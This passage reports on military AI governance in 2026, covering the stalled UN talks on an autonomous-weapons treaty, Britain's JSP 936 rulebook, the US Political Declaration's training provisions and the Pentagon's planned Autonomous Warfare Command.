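In November the 128 member states of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, but the convention works by consensus.

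JSP 936, Britain's main rulebook on military AI, dates from November 2024. It sets out how defence organisations should apply ethical principles such as human responsibility, and requires them to appoint senior officers to oversee this. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His call was about AI in general and leaves open whether a captain who activates an automatic defence is still in control.

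Some of these policies also cover training. The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It says that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits, judge when to use it and reduce the risk of automation bias. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects soldiers' essential skills, which might produce the missing measurements of military deskilling.

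The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo also set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for directing the services on career fields in robotics. If those fields offer long careers, operators could stay with their systems longer than the Patriot crews did.
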